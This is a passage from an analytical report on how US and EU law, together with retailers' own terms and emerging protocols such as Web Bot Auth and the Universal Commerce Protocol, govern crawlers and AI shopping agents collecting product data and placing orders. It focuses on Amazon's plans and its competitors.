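A company that runs a commercial crawler can find it hard to deny that it knew a site's terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio queried a database of website owners every day and received the terms with each answer. The appeals court in New York compared Verio to a person who takes an apple from a roadside stand each day after seeing the price, and held that it had accepted the terms. A retailer that sent Amazon its terms and asked it to stop crawling would be trying to put Amazon in Verio's position.

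Amazon may also have accepted some shops' terms without thinking about crawling. Its Buy for Me agent fills in their checkout forms, and many checkouts require the buyer to agree to the shop's terms. The law is unsettled on whether an agent's click binds Amazon, the customer or both.

#### X Corp. v. Bright Data

Even a valid contract may be unenforceable if it conflicts with federal copyright law. X sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts in breach of X's terms. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed the complaint but allowed X to amend it. He wrote that copying public data from social networks "should generally be governed by the Copyright Act", as quoted in Law360's *Data Scraper Prevails In Spat With X Corp., Judge Finds Copyright Preemption* (2024).

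Courts had usually analyzed such cases under a section of the Copyright Act that overrides state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims. To decide whether a claim was equivalent, they asked whether it had an "extra element". Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) notes that appeals courts disagree on whether a contractual promise counts as one. Alsup instead asked whether X's terms interfered with Congress's goals for copyright law.

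Alsup decided that they did. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence. Under its terms, X could stop anybody from copying the posts or charge for permission, even where copyright law would allow the copying. In effect, X would have had a private copyright system covering material it didn't own and facts that nobody can own. Alsup drew on a passage in *hiQ* about the danger of "information monopolies". Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling* reproduces the passage.

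*X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, praises this approach but describes the case as one of very few to use it. Amazon can make this argument, but it is far from certain to succeed because other judges don't have to follow a trial court's decision.

The argument would also apply less well to a shop. A shop that writes its own descriptions owns them, and forbidding people to copy them is roughly what copyright law already does. The argument is strongest for prices and specifications, because the contract would give the shop control over facts that copyright law lets anyone copy. World Product Graph would mostly need facts of this kind.

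### Copyright in facts, photographs and descriptions

The leading copyright case on facts is *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its directory to Feist, which was compiling a larger one. Feist copied about 1,300 of its listings anyway, including four that Rural had invented to catch copiers. The Supreme Court ruled for Feist. It held that copyright protects only original expression, not facts such as names and telephone numbers, however much work went into collecting them. A compiler can hold copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts, but listing surnames alphabetically isn't original.

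In the United States, Amazon can therefore copy the kettle's price, its dimensions and the type of filter it takes without infringing copyright, and could do the same for every product in the shop. Copyright would protect only an unusually creative way of choosing or organising the range, and Amazon could extract the facts without copying that.

Copyright can, however, protect product photographs. In *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits* (2000), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright protected a photographer's pictures of a vodka bottle because he chose the lighting, angle and background. In 2003 the same court held that other photographers' later pictures of the bottle did not infringe his copyright, because there are only so many ways to photograph a bottle. Amazon could photograph the kettle from the same angle, but it could not freely use the shop's picture.

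Copyright protection for written descriptions varies more. It barely covers "1.7 litres, brushed steel", but it does cover a paragraph about Sunday mornings in a farmhouse kitchen. The shop may not own everything on the page, since customers normally own their reviews and many shops use the manufacturer's photographs. If a brand licensed those photographs to Amazon as part of the World Product Graph agreements, the shop could not object to Amazon using them.

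Even a crawler that collects only facts has to copy the whole page first. The judge in *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com* allowed this as fair use, an exception to copyright that permits some unlicensed copying. Tickets.com had kept its copies of event pages only briefly, to extract details such as dates and prices, and had published those facts in its own format. Amazon could follow the same procedure.

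Displaying the photographs would be riskier. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit found that thumbnails in Google's image search were probably fair use. Amazon was a defendant because it showed Google's results on its own site. A small picture that helps people find the original fits that ruling reasonably well. Shop Direct is arguably similar, because it sends customers to the shop. Buy for Me is less similar, because a larger picture there helps Amazon take an order without the customer seeing the shop's page.

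Small shops would have trouble using even a good copyright claim. The owner of an American work has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing. If the copying began before registration, the owner usually can't claim the damages set by statute and has to prove what the copying cost, which may be very little for one product photo.

### Getting past a technical lock

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking of pirated DVDs and software. Google and Reddit have both sued SerpApi under the act. SerpApi sends Google automated searches and sells the results.

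In January 2025, Google introduced SearchGuard, which sends unfamiliar visitors a test that a person's browser completes without the person noticing. Google says SerpApi made its queries look human and passed one browser's successful answer to browsers that had never taken the test. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025, and PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on 20 July 2026.

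She reasoned that many results pages contain no copyrighted material, so a lock in front of them doesn't protect a copyrighted work. Google can't bring that part of its claim again. Other pages include pictures that Google has licensed. For those, she reasoned, the lock has to operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google had not described what its licences provided.

Google filed a new complaint in August. One licence it described requires commercially reasonable efforts to protect a partner's content from outside access, according to Search Engine Journal. SerpApi asked for a second dismissal and called the remaining case "a shadow of its former self", as PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (2026) reports. The judge dismissed the new complaint on 9 November. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against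 SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, notes that she did not declare SerpApi's scraping lawful and that the case would end for good unless Google amended its complaint again by 30 November. It isn't known whether Google met the deadline.

#### Reddit's case

Reddit licenses its posts to Google, which shows extracts in its search results. In October 2025, Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies, saying they had bypassed SearchGuard to take those extracts. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July that Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York had let most of the DMCA claims against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead.

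SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any human visitor can read. Engelmayer disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for everyone else, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). He also thought extracts of several sentences could be original enough for copyright. He distinguished Google's own case partly because Reddit had described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google. But he dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because copyright law displaced them.

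Although the two judges reached different results, both accepted that disguising automated queries can count as circumvention, and neither has ruled on what SerpApi actually did.

A shop that takes its own photographs would be in a better position than Google, because it would both own the pictures and run the system that controls access to them. The DMCA sets minimum damages of $200 for each act of circumvention. If a disguised crawler got past the shop's bot detection to copy 3,000 product pages, and a court counted each page as one act, the shop could claim at least $600,000. A judge might hesitate to count that way. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that SerpApi calculated the same minimum, applied to Google's own figures, would come to $7.06 trillion.

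Amazon would face this risk only if its crawler got around a barrier. The crawlers it has documented identify themselves, and Reuters's reporting on the plan doesn't mention disguise. Ignoring robots.txt probably wouldn't count as getting around a barrier. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein ruled in a case against OpenAI that ignoring the file doesn't violate the DMCA's ban on circumvention, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. Stein compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

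### Europe's right in databases

In 1996 the European Union created a right that protects some of the work *Feist* leaves unprotected. A database's maker has this right if obtaining, checking or presenting the contents took a substantial investment. The maker can stop others from taking all or a substantial part of the database, or making that much of it available to the public. It can also stop them from repeatedly and systematically taking small parts in a way that harms its legitimate interests. The right lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment can begin a new 15-year term.

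Many databases don't qualify for the EU's database right. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice held that the cost of creating data doesn't count towards qualifying. That probably excludes the effort a shop puts into setting its own prices. Collecting specifications from 200 manufacturers and checking them would count, so a shop with a carefully researched catalogue has a better claim than one that copies what its suppliers send. Only makers based in the EU can hold the right, so an American shop can't claim it.

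#### Innoweb and CV-Online Latvia

In *Innoweb v Wegener* (2013), the Dutch company Innoweb ran a search engine for used cars. It passed each user's query in real time to other car sites, including Wegener's AutoTrack, which had up to 200,000 advertisements. Innoweb sent AutoTrack about 100,000 queries a day. Although it showed each user only a few results, the court held that it was making all or a substantial part of the database available. Its search form offered much the same functions as AutoTrack's, and its users had little reason to visit AutoTrack except to follow up a particular car. The court thought this came close to a parasitic competing product.

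The court narrowed the right in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021). CV-Online ran a website of job advertisements. Melons ran a search engine that copied and indexed advertisements from several such sites, showed details such as the job title and employer, and linked to the originals. The court held that Melons was taking and reusing a substantial part of the database, but that CV-Online could forbid this only if it threatened CV-Online's chance of recovering its investment. National courts must also weigh the maker's interests against those of users and competitors, who may benefit from new ways to find information.

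World Product Graph would copy far more than Innoweb's live queries did, so it should be easy to prove that Amazon took a substantial part. The dispute would be about whether the copying caused harm. If Amazon used a Dutch shop's catalogue only to send shoppers there, as Shop Direct does in America, the shop might gain from it. If Alexa for Shopping used the same data to recommend a kettle from Amazon's own warehouse, the shop's spending on its catalogue would help fund a competitor's research.

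#### Ryanair v PR Aviation

PR Aviation's website compared the prices of budget flights and charged a commission for booking them. It took fares from Ryanair's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that forbade commercial scraping. The Dutch courts found that neither copyright nor the database right protected Ryanair's data.

PR Aviation argued that it could still use the data lawfully, because the EU's database directive gives lawful users some freedoms that a contract can't remove. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2015 because the directive guarantees those freedoms only for databases it protects. The owner of an unprotected database can set whatever contractual limits national law allows. Oddly, a company can therefore sometimes impose stricter terms on a database the directive doesn't protect than on one it does.

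#### Copying for analysis

Since 2019, EU law has also had an exception to copyright and the database right for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Anyone with lawful access to a page may copy it for this purpose, even commercially, unless the rights holder has opted out. For material online, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. The exception covers only the copying and extraction needed for the analysis, so it would not let Amazon display the shop's photographs or make its catalogue available to customers.

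Where Amazon's copying takes place may matter too. Under *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012), a company can infringe a country's database right from abroad by aiming the data at people in that country. Shop Direct and Buy for Me serve only American customers. The law is unsettled on whether a Dutch shop could use its database right against an American product that relied on its catalogue.

### One shop in four situations

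Suppose the kettle shop has 3,000 products and an identical sister shop in Rotterdam. Amazon's crawler uses its real name and reads every product page once a day, about one request every 29 seconds. Amazon has no agreement with either shop. The table shows each shop's best claims.

| The shop's pages | Best claims in the US | Best claims in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | Copyright, if Amazon displays the shop's photographs or descriptions | The same copyright claim, and the database right if Amazon makes much of the catalogue available |
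| Closed by robots.txt | The same as for open pages | Copyright and the database right, possibly even if Amazon only analyses the pages |
| Behind terms that visitors must accept | Contract, though copyright law may displace it | Contract, perhaps with the database right |
| Behind a login | The CFAA and contract | Computer-crime law, contract and perhaps the database right |

#### Open pages

The American shop can do very little if Amazon keeps only facts. A CFAA claim is weak because the page is open to the public, and a trespass claim is weaker because a request every 29 seconds won't strain a modern server. Terms at the bottom of the page don't help unless Amazon knew about them and accepted them by its conduct. The shop has a much stronger case if Amazon copies its photographs into listings, as some merchants say happened with Buy for Me.

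The Rotterdam shop has the database right, but it would have to prove that it invested in the database and that Amazon's crawling threatens that investment. The mining exception also allows Amazon to copy the pages for analysis, because the shop hasn't objected. The shop can sue over photographs without registering them first, and some EU countries, such as Germany, protect even photographs that show no particular creativity.

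#### Pages closed by robots.txt

In the United States, a robots.txt ban has little legal effect. LinkedIn had one, and the Ninth Circuit still doubted that hiQ needed authorization to crawl its public pages. Stein's ruling also makes a DMCA claim weak. The ban could help a retailer show that Amazon knew it wasn't welcome, but the retailer would still have to show that the crawling was wrongful under another law.

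The same few lines could matter much more in Rotterdam, because they may count as a machine-readable reservation. If they do, Amazon loses the mining exception and has to defend the copying without it. Courts have not settled which wording is enough. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court refused to treat a ban written in ordinary English on a photo agency's website as machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the copying took place. A robots.txt rule aimed at Amazon's crawler has a better chance of counting, but a file that names only GPTBot is unlikely to reserve any rights against Amazon.

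#### Pages behind an accepted contract

Suppose the American shop makes visitors tick a box accepting its terms before they see any product, and those terms forbid automated collection. If Amazon's crawler ticks the box, breach of contract becomes the shop's best claim. Amazon would probably cite *X Corp.* and argue that the shop can't use a contract to control facts. The shop would reply that many courts treat a promise as something more than copyright, and that it owns much of what Amazon copied. Either side could win. The shop would also have to prove its losses or persuade a judge to order Amazon to stop.

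The tick-box is a doubtful basis for a CFAA claim. Anyone can get past it, so it looks more like a condition on using the site than a barrier to access.

*Ryanair* puts the Rotterdam shop in a strong position if the database right doesn't protect its catalogue. If the right does protect it, the shop can rely on both the right and the contract, but it can't forbid a lawful user to take insubstantial parts. Either shop would lose customers by requiring visitors to accept a contract, because some people leave when asked to agree to something, and search engines might stop showing its products.

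#### Pages behind a login

The American shop's position is strongest when its pages are behind a password, as Sammy Gorin's wholesale prices are. A password is the kind of barrier that the court in *hiQ* found missing from LinkedIn's public pages, so a crawler that gets past one without permission probably violates the CFAA. Creating an account usually involves accepting terms, which also gives the shop a contract claim. A DMCA claim is plausible too if the password protects the shop's own photographs.

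The shop could still fail to prove enough loss. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by causing another company to enter the part of Ryanair's website that requires an account. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved losses of $5,000. A small shop that spent an afternoon reading its server logs might also struggle to prove that much.

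A 2013 EU directive requires member countries to criminalize entering a computer system without permission by breaching a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. National laws differ in what counts as a breach, but using a stolen or invented login carries much more legal risk than reading a public page.

Amazon might instead use the login of a customer who agreed to lend it. The crawler would then have a user, but Amazon's computers would still contact the shop's server directly. That would put Amazon closer to Power Ventures than to Perplexity. Power Ventures lost under the CFAA even though its users had consented.

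## How other retailers and AI companies arrange access

Because the law protects shops unevenly against crawlers and agents, companies have written their own access rules. eBay requires developers to ask permission first. Shopify, whose software runs millions of independent shops, has built a separate access point for agents. Walmart has put its own assistant inside other companies' chatbots, and Google already runs a product database much like the one Amazon is planning.

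| Company | Who may read product data | Who may buy through software | What the seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | Software with eBay's permission | Agents with eBay's permission | Nothing specified |
| Shopify | AI services connected to its catalogue, and crawlers within rate limits | Agents that get the buyer's approval | Orders from AI chats, with no extra Shopify fee |
| Walmart | ChatGPT and Gemini, through Walmart's assistant | Shoppers in those chatbots, through Walmart's own account and payment system | Walmart, as the seller, keeps the customer relationship |
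| Google | Google, through feeds and crawling | Shoppers in Google's AI services, at shops that have agreed | Free listings and visitors |

### Four sets of terms

#### eBay

Since 20 February 2026, eBay's User Agreement has named "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots" among the software it bans. *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* (Morton, 2026) compares the old and new versions and shows that eBay added these as examples to an older ban on robots, scrapers and "other automated means". The examples also include any process that tries to place orders "without human review", but an agent that fills the basket and leaves the last click to a person still needs eBay's "prior express permission" because it uses automated means.

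eBay had already put similar wording in its robots.txt file in December 2025, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* reports that the file names several AI companies, including Perplexity.

eBay's ban on AI shopping agents exempts companies that get prior approval, as E-Commerce Times' *eBay Passes on Agentic Shopping* points out. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that OpenAI is exempt, because eBay took part in a trial of OpenAI's Operator agent. eBay is not known to have published criteria for approval, so large AI companies can negotiate access, but small developers are effectively banned. eBay treated the auction search site Bidder's Edge similarly in 1999.

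#### Shopify

In July 2025 Shopify added a notice headed "Checkouts are for humans" to the robots.txt files of its merchants' shops. The notice, quoted in Shopifreaks' *Shopify & Amazon block agentic AI bots and begin the war* (2025), bans scraping, "buy-for-me" agents and any process that pays without a final review, and directs "legitimate integrators" to Shopify's own checkout software. Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025) describes the notice as an attempt to keep agents out.

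In May 2026 Shopify began giving agents much more detailed directions in a file called agents.md, which it publishes on its merchants' websites. The file explains how software can search the shop and place an order. Shero's *Guide to llms.txt and agents.md for eCommerce in 2027* examined the copy on the website of the shoe brand Allbirds on 1 December. According to that copy, agents should get the buyer's authorization before any order, identify their traffic, and slow down when the server returns an error for too many requests.

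Shopify also collects its merchants' product data in the Shopify Catalog, which selected AI services can search. The catalog automatically includes every eligible product. A merchant can block individual AI services, but Shopify says, "You can't opt out of Shopify Catalog itself." Amazon, by contrast, lets a shop leave Shop Direct altogether.

Shopify's merchants have less reason to complain, though, because they chose Shopify as a supplier and the data comes from their own stock records. This makes it less likely that a sold-out product will be listed for sale or shown with the wrong photograph. eCommerce Fastlane's *Shopify Agentic Storefronts* says that merchants also remain the legal seller and keep their customer data, and that Shopify opened AI channels to 5.6 million merchants by default on 24 March.

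But Shopify's interests don't always match its merchants'. Shero objects that the default agents.md recommends Shopify's own payment service and includes a link for starting a new Shopify store. Merchants can replace the file, but they may not know it exists. According to No7 Software's *Shopify Quietly Auto-Shipped /llms.txt, /agents.md and /.well-known/ucp* (2026), Shopify switched on the files without emailing anyone.

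The Paypers reports no transaction fees beyond the standard processing rates, but The Keyword reports that OpenAI takes 4% of sales completed through ChatGPT's checkout. That fee may rarely apply now, because OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* says users check out in the merchant's own online store.

#### Walmart

At first, Walmart let customers complete purchases inside ChatGPT through Instant Checkout, OpenAI's payment system. Walmart (2025) announced the plan that October, and The Paypers reports that about 200,000 products were available this way from November.

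Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that, according to Walmart executive Daniel Danker, shoppers who had to pay inside ChatGPT bought about a third as often as those who clicked through to Walmart's website. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and the two groups may have been looking at different products, but Walmart gave up on the checkout system because the gap was so large.

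In March 2026 Walmart put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT instead. A shopper can ask ChatGPT for a kettle, then move into a Walmart environment to link her account, use her loyalty benefits and pay. According to Payments Dive, OpenAI said at the time that Instant Checkout had lacked flexibility and that OpenAI would let merchants use their own checkouts. Walmart has since added Sparky to Google's Gemini, GeekWire reports.

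Walmart's approach gives it most of what Amazon says it wants from outside agents. Walmart knows when a sale comes from a chatbot, and it controls the account and the payment. But it gives up being the first place shoppers ask, which Amazon has so far refused to do. Shoppers start with OpenAI or Google, which can recommend a different shop.

#### Google

In May 2025, Google said its product database, the Shopping Graph, held more than 50 billion listings and that it refreshed 2 billion of them every hour. Merchants supply many of the listings by uploading feeds to Google's Merchant Center. Google also crawls shops' websites and reads the structured data in their pages, so a shop's products can appear in search results even if the shop has never uploaded a feed.

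Google's approach is very close to the plan for World Product Graph, which would also combine feeds from willing companies with crawling. Google also crawls public pages unless robots.txt blocks it. A shop can block Storebot-Google, the crawler for Google's shopping pages, without disappearing from ordinary search. It is not known whether World Product Graph would offer shops the same choice.

The Paypers says brands that use another company's shop software but list their products through Shopify must link their Google Merchant Center account and consent before Google's AI services can sell their goods. Google therefore requires more explicit permission to sell a product than to list it, whereas Amazon's Buy for Me began ordering from shops that had not agreed to either listing or sales.

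The main difference is that Google, which has no retail stock comparable to Amazon's, has usually sent shoppers to the merchant's website, while Amazon could use the same data to sell its own stock. Google also has reasons to steer shoppers, since it sells advertising and has its own services to promote. In 2017 the European Commission fined it €2.4 billion for placing its own price-comparison service above rivals' in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

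### A signed request

A shop can admit some agents and block others only if it can tell them apart. User agent strings are easy to fake, and a network address may belong to a cloud company that rents the same machines to thousands of customers. A shop could give each agent a password, but an agent that visits a million shops would need a separate password for each.

Web Bot Auth is the leading proposal for solving this. The current draft, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, comes from engineers at Cloudflare and Google and is going through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. An agent fetching the steel kettle's page might send this, in simplified form:

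```
GET /products/steel-kettle
Host: kettleshop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1796472000;expires=1796472060;
  keyid="k7Qz...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mF3x...:
```

The process has five steps:

1. Before the agent visits any shop, its developer creates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key. The developer publishes the public key on its own website, agent.example.
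2. The agent writes its request and adds that web address, the time, an expiry time and a short code identifying the key.
3. It computes a signature from these details and the shop's domain name, which "@authority" stands for, using the private key.
4. The shop gets the public key from agent.example, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has used another key or changed any of the signed details.
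5. The shop decides whether to serve the page.

The signature covers the shop's domain, so nobody can reuse it at a different shop. Someone who intercepted this request could resend it to the kettle shop, but only until it expires 60 seconds later.

A valid signature proves only that the request came from someone with a key that agent.example publishes. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to be there. A developer with a bad reputation can also abandon one address and set up another. The system works best for honest developers who want shops to recognise them, and it would stop an impostor from passing as Googlebot.

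Signing requests with a private key also suits some agents better than others. Muse runs on Meta's computers, where Meta could keep the key safe. Comet runs on its users' own computers, and a key that Perplexity copied to all of them wouldn't stay private for long. Perplexity could instead sign each request on its servers, though this would add some delay and complexity.

Developers also need a reason to sign their bots' requests. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent honestly labelled bots to merchants' sites, many of the sites refused them. Shopify has tried to change that incentive. Its *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* (2026) explains that, since 30 May 2026, Shopify has applied its strictest rate limits to bots that don't sign their requests and given higher limits to those that do. Operators can apply for even higher limits if they need them.

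Signing requests doesn't always get a crawler access. In *Third-party Web Bot Auth crawler receives immediate 429s from OCI*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, the operator of a coffee-data crawler reports that several Shopify stores refused its signed requests in July, although the same crawler had worked from a home internet connection. The operator couldn't tell whether Shopify had rejected the signature or distrusted the data centre. If it was the data centre, a signature still counts for less than a household internet address, which a dishonest crawler can rent.

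### A purchase through a commerce protocol

Signing lets a shop identify an agent, but the agent still has to navigate the site. Comet does this by taking screenshots and clicking. A commerce protocol replaces the screenshots with an agreed set of commands.

Google and Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google announced in January 2026. Shopify's merchants get it automatically. If the kettle shop used Shopify, an agent could buy the kettle in six steps, which No7 Software lists as discover, search, cart, checkout, fulfil and complete:

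1. The agent opens a file at a fixed address on the shop's website, /.well-known/ucp. The file lists the versions of the protocol that the shop supports, the ways it accepts payment, and the address to which agents should send commands.
2. The agent searches the catalogue for kettles, and the shop returns matching products as structured data.
3. It adds the $45 kettle to a cart and gives the shopper's country and currency, so that the shop can return the right price.
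4. It opens a checkout.
5. It chooses a delivery option, such as one that arrives by Friday.
6. The shopper approves the order, and the agent pays by one of the methods in the shop's file, such as Google Pay.

Shopify requires explicit human approval before payment. A related standard, AP2, provides proof that a person approved the spending, which could help merchants worried about chargebacks.

A shop has good reasons to prefer this to Comet's method. The agent gets the current price from the shop's own records and can't press the wrong button. The legal position is also simpler, because the shop has published the address for agents to use. The agent's server may well still contact the shop's server directly, which the Perplexity ruling might treat as access by the agent's operator.

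The shopper may get less information. A catalogue search may miss the old kettle's filter if only a customer review mentions it. She also doesn't see the rest of the shop, including anything else the owner hoped she would buy, which is the same complaint Amazon makes about outside agents.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a competing standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which connects merchants' product feeds and checkouts to ChatGPT. Since OpenAI retreated from Instant Checkout, shoppers have paid through the merchant's own checkout. Shero advises shops that don't use Shopify to support both protocols, because ChatGPT uses this one and Google's AI services use the other.

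#### Amazon joins the council

Amazon was not among UCP's original partners. On 24 April 2026 it joined the Tech Council, the body that steers the standard, along with Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe. Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) described the industry as converging on a single standard. That was premature, because ChatGPT still used a different one. Modern Retail's *Amazon joins Google-backed shopping effort, suggesting a shift in AI strategy* (2026) suggested that Amazon's decision might mark a change of direction.

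If so, it was a limited one. Five months later Amazon blocked Muse, whose maker had joined the council on the same day as Amazon. A council seat gives Amazon a say in the rules without obliging it to let outside agents into its store. Amazon could also benefit from UCP when it buys from other shops, since the protocol would give Buy for Me a cleaner way to place orders than filling in their checkout forms.

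### How much shoppers use these channels

Agents and chatbots still bring shops only a small share of their orders, but the share is growing. *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Shopify merchants' orders from AI searches more than tripled in the year to the third quarter. Shopify described the starting base as small and gave no number. Its merchants sold $119 billion of goods that quarter, up 29%, so orders from AI searches grew much faster than total sales.

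Adobe's figures for Cyber Monday 2026, cited by Shero, show that visits to American retail websites from AI services rose 91% in a year. These visitors were 72% more likely to buy than others, up from 17% a year earlier. Adobe measured people who clicked through to a shop, whereas Walmart's poor results in ChatGPT came from people who had to pay in the chat. Shoppers seem more willing to take advice from a chatbot than to pay through one. Visitors from chatbots may also buy more often because they have already finished their research.

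Neither figure measures how many purchases agents completed. When Shero tested eight stores in June and again in December, only those on Shopify published instructions for agents. Most existing support for UCP may therefore come from a decision Shopify made for its merchants, which is weak evidence of whether retailers in general want agents.

### Amazon's shopping assistant for other retailers

Amazon also sells its agent technology to the retailers it competes with. In May 2026, a week after Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping, its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduced the Agentic Shopping Assistant. It gives retailers starter code, a design to follow and help from AWS staff, so they can build an assistant for their website with their own catalogue and brand voice. Amazon says this takes about 60 days.

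The fashion brand Kate Spade was the first customer. Its assistant helps people choose gifts by asking about the occasion and the recipient. Testing alone took about two and a half months, so 60 days may be optimistic for a careful retailer. The assistant's design drew on questions shoppers had asked Amazon's own assistant and on the answers that led to sales, information Kate Spade could hardly have collected itself.

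Amazon warns retailers that without an AI presence of their own they risk depending on general-purpose "answer engines". Kartik Hosanagar, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, similarly told Retail Dive that outside AI tools could shift power from retailers to technology platforms. The warning is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Amazon's planned database, World Product Graph. Amazon argues that a specialty retailer knows its products better than any intermediary, yet the database would collect much of that knowledge and make Amazon an intermediary.

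GeekWire notes that retailers would have to trust the cloud division of a company whose shop competes with them. AWS says retailers will keep control of their customer data, product catalogues and business rules. That promise is valuable, especially for conversations with customers, from which a competitor could learn what people want and can't find. AWS has a strong commercial reason to keep it, because retailers that caught Amazon looking at their data could move their business to Microsoft or Google.

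But it covers what a retailer gives to AWS, and it isn't known to restrict what Amazon's shopping business collects from the retailer's public website. Kate Spade could keep full control of the catalogue in its AWS account while an Amazon crawler copied most of the same product details from Kate Spade's product pages.

### The rules in dispute

#### Identification

Amazon and Shopify want agents to identify themselves, and engineers at Cloudflare and Google are writing a standard for doing so. Perplexity and Meta have good reason not to label their agents as long as labels mainly help shops block them. Shopify gives signed agents better access than anonymous ones, whereas Amazon's Agent Terms offer nothing in return for identification. A duty to identify agents would be much easier to accept if shops also had to say which agents they admit and why.

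#### Prior consent or opt-out

eBay and Amazon demand permission in advance from software that enters their own stores. Perplexity's answer is that the shopper has already given permission for her own account.

Google, Amazon and Shopify all include shops' product data by default and let shops opt out, assuming that most want to be found. The stationery and clothing shops that discovered their products on Amazon would have preferred to be asked first. Google's approach to checkout suggests a reasonable compromise, in which a company may list a product until the shop objects but needs the shop's consent before taking orders.

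#### Payment or traffic in return

Websites have long let search engines crawl them in exchange for visitors. A shop gets less from this exchange when a chatbot answers the question itself, because the shop bears the cost of the crawl and the customer may never visit. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites charge AI crawlers for each page. Publishers have the most obvious interest in it, since they sell the content of their pages. Shops make their money from products, so they may be glad to let a chatbot use their product descriptions for free if it leads to sales.

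Amazon's arrangements with other sites offer different benefits. Shop Direct sends visitors to retailers' sites, Buy for Me sends retailers orders without visits, and sites that admit Amazonbot may earn a slightly higher affiliate commission. It is not known what retailers would get from being crawled for World Product Graph. If Amazon used the data only to answer questions and sell its own stock, they would get nothing.

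#### Reciprocity

A reciprocity rule would require a company that crawls other shops to let them crawl its own pages. The Amazon seller who complained that sellers "can't even scrape our own listings" was asking for something like this, but no large company is known to have proposed it as a general rule. Google, which built its search engine by crawling other people's websites, doesn't follow it either and sued SerpApi for collecting its search results.

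Google would presumably answer that it sends websites visitors, while SerpApi sends Google none. That is a fair point, and it suggests that reciprocity matters most when the crawler's owner gives nothing else back. Equal access would also help Walmart, which could use a copy of Amazon's catalogue, far more than it would help a stationery shop with one employee. A small shop would probably gain more from being able to refuse Amazon's crawler by name, or from a promise that Amazon would link to the pages it copied.
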